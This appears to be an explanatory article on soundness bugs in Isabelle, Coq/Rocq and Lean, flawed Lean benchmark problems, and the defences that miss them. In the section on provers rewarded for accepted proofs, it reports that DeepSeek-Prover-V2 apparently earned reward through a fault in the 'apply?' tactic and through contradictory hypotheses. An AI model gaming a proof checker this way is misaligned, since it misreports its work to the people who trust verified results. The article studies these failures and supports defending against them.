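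Isabelle lets users define new types and overload constants, which means defining the same constant separately for different types. Kunčar and Popescu found that Isabelle's checks missed some circular definitions that combined the two. For example, one definition could create a type T whose members are True and a truth value c, and another could make c true if and only if T has more than one member. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

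An earlier analysis had covered an idealised version of Isabelle that did not mix the two kinds of definition. Kunčar and Popescu proposed stricter checks and proved that any theory that passes them is consistent. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) then gave a machine-checked proof of consistency for the logic with overloading, and reported two fixable mistakes in Kunčar and Popescu's argument about variable names and substitution. By Gödel's second theorem, such a proof has to assume something that the logic itself cannot prove. The proof also doesn't cover Isabelle's code, so a bug there could still let a contradiction through.

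### Proofs of False in Coq and Rocq

In March 2015, the Shape of Code blog post *Coq used to prove that false is true* reported that someone had used a bug in Coq (now Rocq) to prove False. A package called Falso offered a proof of False to anyone who installed it. Its description, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, credits Maxime Dénès with the technique and includes a one-step proof that every proposition holds. Coq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and it listed none for this one. Version 8.4.6 fixed the bug.

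The Coq developers keep a public file of their most serious faults. The copy in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, from version 8.20, runs to 811 lines.

A later fault affected the check that recursive definitions terminate. Without this check, a user could define a number that equals its own successor, and subtracting the number from both sides would give 0 = 1. According to Red Hat, the check overlooked certain groups of functions that call one another. The fault appeared in Coq 8.20, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it.

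Another fault concerned universes, the levels into which Rocq sorts types to prevent paradoxes like Russell's. A user can switch off the universe check inside one module, and the check should resume when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* explains that in versions up to 9.2.0 the kernel kept accepting forbidden terms after the module closed, while the command that displays the setting showed the check as enabled. A user could then prove False without adding any axiom. The Linux distribution Fedora shipped a corrected version and closed its report, Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026), on 6 October 2026.

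### Lean in the summer of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

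Lean's developers explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel generates an auxiliary definition to process some type definitions. Certain arguments dropped out of it, so the kernel never checked them. nanoda did check them, but the old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression that got past both programs. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

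nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before that report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models able to find such bugs had only recently become available.

The postmortem describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory, whose rules do not permit the proof. The normal input route would also have caught the bad definition, which reached the kernel only because a program sent it there directly, so ordinary mathematical work in Lean was unlikely to contain the error. However, an agent that acts on whatever the kernel accepts could still act on an invalid proof, even if the written rules are consistent.

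Other faults came to light within a few weeks. Lean's developers had fixed one on 22 July that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). They released the Collatz fix on 28 July and several more corrections on 21 August (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of the August faults with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to write two different proofs of False.

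| Date of fix | What was wrong | Effect on separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A program running in the same process could make the kernel accept a false proof. | Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was not affected. |
| 28 July | The kernel left some arguments in type definitions unchecked. | An older nanoda accepted the false proof because of its own bug. |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons. | nanoda rejected both known false proofs. |
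| 21 August | The kernel could fail to recognise that an expression was not well formed. | nanoda accepted the false proof too. |
| 21 August | A counter in memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB free. | nanoda was not affected. |

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying a few lines of nonsense as a checked proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the underlying fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text.

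Some verification tools use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. Such a tool can ask the solver for a run in which the program being verified misbehaves, and treat the answer "no solution" as proof that no such run exists. A wrong "no solution" therefore has the same effect as a false proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, that could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

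### Axioms that users add

A Lean user can declare any proposition P as an axiom, and the kernel will then accept P without proof. It does not check whether the new axiom is consistent with the rest of the theory.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of problems used to test automated provers. Each problem is a statement in Lean that the prover has to prove. The audit covered 10,318 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also produced machine-checkable evidence of a defect. The check for axioms and unfinished proofs gave 199 warnings, all in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems.

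If a file declares a problem's statement as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom. If the statement is also false, the whole file becomes inconsistent and every other problem in it has a proof. Some problem collections contain false statements. One ProverBench problem claims that if x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, then x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with no condition linking u and n to x and y. Setting x = 1, y = 0, u = 0 and n = 1 satisfies the premise but reduces the conclusion to 1 = 2 + √3.

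Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", carries a similar risk because later code can use the unproved statement as if it were a theorem. For unsolved problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a different keyword that displays a statement without making it available in proofs.

Another tactic saves time by compiling a calculation, running it, and trusting the answer. It relies on an axiom that, in effect, makes the compiler's results count as proofs, so the axiom is safe only if the compiler is correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of False this way.

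### Hypotheses that contradict each other

An earlier version of the collection CombiBench contained a problem about an infinite periodic word, a sequence of letters that repeats after N places, where N is the smallest period. The Lean version required that no natural number less than N be a period. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and a prover could derive False from them, and the desired conclusion from False, without reasoning about words. The maintainers have since corrected the statement.

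Lean assigns a value to some operations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are consistent, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that has a trivial proof or no proof.

A wrong translation can also make a statement false instead of vacuous. miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, included the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The sum should contain 2k + 1 for each k from 0 to n − 1, but the Lean version was missing a pair of brackets, so it added up the terms 2k and then added 1 once. For n = 2, this gives 3 instead of 4. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem among its corrections to miniF2F.

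Vacuous problems raise a prover's score because they are easy to prove, while false ones lower it because no prover can solve them if the system is sound. In a small experiment, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 defective statements that were unprovable as written. Two provers solved none of them, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

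The audit found conclusive evidence of 13 defects in an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, 6 in a later revision, and none in the version from the company Harmonic. Papers often do not specify which version they used, so their scores may not be comparable.

### Provers rewarded for accepted proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in Lean. Ren and colleagues trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

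This reward does not distinguish a valid argument from one that exploits a fault in the checker. If a model found a general proof of False, the same few lines would earn full reward on every problem, much as an inconsistent theory would let the Gödel machine justify any rewrite. Contradictory hypotheses can also earn a model the reward, but only on the problem that contains them. Ren and colleagues selected difficult training problems that an earlier version of the model could solve, and a vacuous problem can meet this criterion because it has a proof.

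The larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 university-level problems in the PutnamBench collection. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 that the larger one could not, which surprised Ren and colleagues and brought the total to 62. They called this "skill discovery" and noted that the small model often used certain facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

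Lean users soon became suspicious of a published proof. One pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that it seemed to prove nothing difficult and ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Participants discussed whether the problem was wrong or DeepSeek's checking software was faulty. The proof used "apply?", a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. It is meant to help while someone is writing a proof and, like "sorry", leaves the proof unfinished.

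Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain why Lean reported success. In versions before 4.20.0, the unfinished step could coincide with another error that made Lean stop before it passed the theorem to the kernel. Here, that other error came from the way the proofs handled cardinal numbers. Lean reported success because the usual warning about an incomplete proof did not appear. Ren and colleagues had used version 4.9.0. The theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel had not accepted a contradiction.

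At least three of DeepSeek's published solutions depended on this fault, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model outperformed the large one on some problems because it had learned to exploit the tactic. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published proofs. Both models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but only the small one showed the pattern.

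DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also appears to have used a contradiction in a problem. A contributor to another discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) found that miniF2F contained a wrongly translated algebra problem. Kimina, an earlier prover, had not solved it, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did, using a tactic that replaces the goal with False, the natural way to use contradictory hypotheses. Thomas Zhu, who took part in the discussion, thought the model might have learned to recognise such errors during training.

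*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof in which the small model used the "apply?" fault. It looked like an ordinary proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, but its inductive step tried several legitimate tactics and fell back on "apply?" when they failed. The proof compiled, but an additional audit flagged it.

A prover can also expose translation errors that people have missed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a problem from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

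### What the defences miss

| Defence | Fault in the kernel | Contradictory axioms | Contradictory hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | detects the false proof unless the checker has the same fault or another suitable one | no protection | no protection |
| List of axioms used | no protection | identifies the axioms, but not whether they are consistent | no protection |
| Attempt to prove False | works only if the search happens to use the fault | works if the search finds a contradiction | works if the search finds a contradiction |

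An independent checker is most useful if its author wrote it from scratch. lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the fault behind the Collatz disproof because its author had adapted the faulty part from the official kernel. nanoda did not have that fault, but it has had others. According to Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, it once accepted a proof of False when given a wrong rule of calculation. The test targets checkers that compare the supplied rules with themselves instead of with rules they have worked out independently.

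Two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake about an ordinary proof, but the Collatz proof combined a fault in each program. Someone who searches for false proofs, or a training process that rewards them, can select those that pass every check. Adding a checker makes this harder but does not rule it out. Old versions of checkers are a particular risk. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives a proof based on the Collatz fault to 19 programs, and fifteen reject it. The two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program that only parses its input.

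Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and excludes some unsafe tactics. It still relies on a kernel, and they warn that some of the 2026 faults could get past it unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

A list of the axioms a proof depends on shows any use of "sorry", trust in the compiler, and anything else a user has declared as an axiom. One participant in a third discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) said that such a list would have caught the fault in DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs. But it gives no warning when the kernel is wrong, as the empty list for Falso showed. The list can also be incomplete. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking Inlined Through* describes how Rocq can lose the record that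 part of a proof was written with the universe check turned off. Print Assumptions then reports that a theorem depends on nothing unusual, even if it rests on a proof of False. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the file. The developers list the fault as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for users who do not run coqchk.

To look for contradictory hypotheses, one can remove a theorem's conclusion and ask a prover to derive False from what remains. If the prover succeeds and the checker is sound, the theorem is vacuous. If the prover fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory, because the proof may be longer than the search allows. The test also flags some good theorems whose purpose is to show that their hypotheses are contradictory. For example, one way to state that √2 is irrational is "if a and b are whole numbers, b is not 0 and a² = 2b², then False".

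The test also does not detect a statement that is consistent but wrong, such as the weakened Erdős problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems, using 92 examples with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. The researchers still consider human review the most reliable check.
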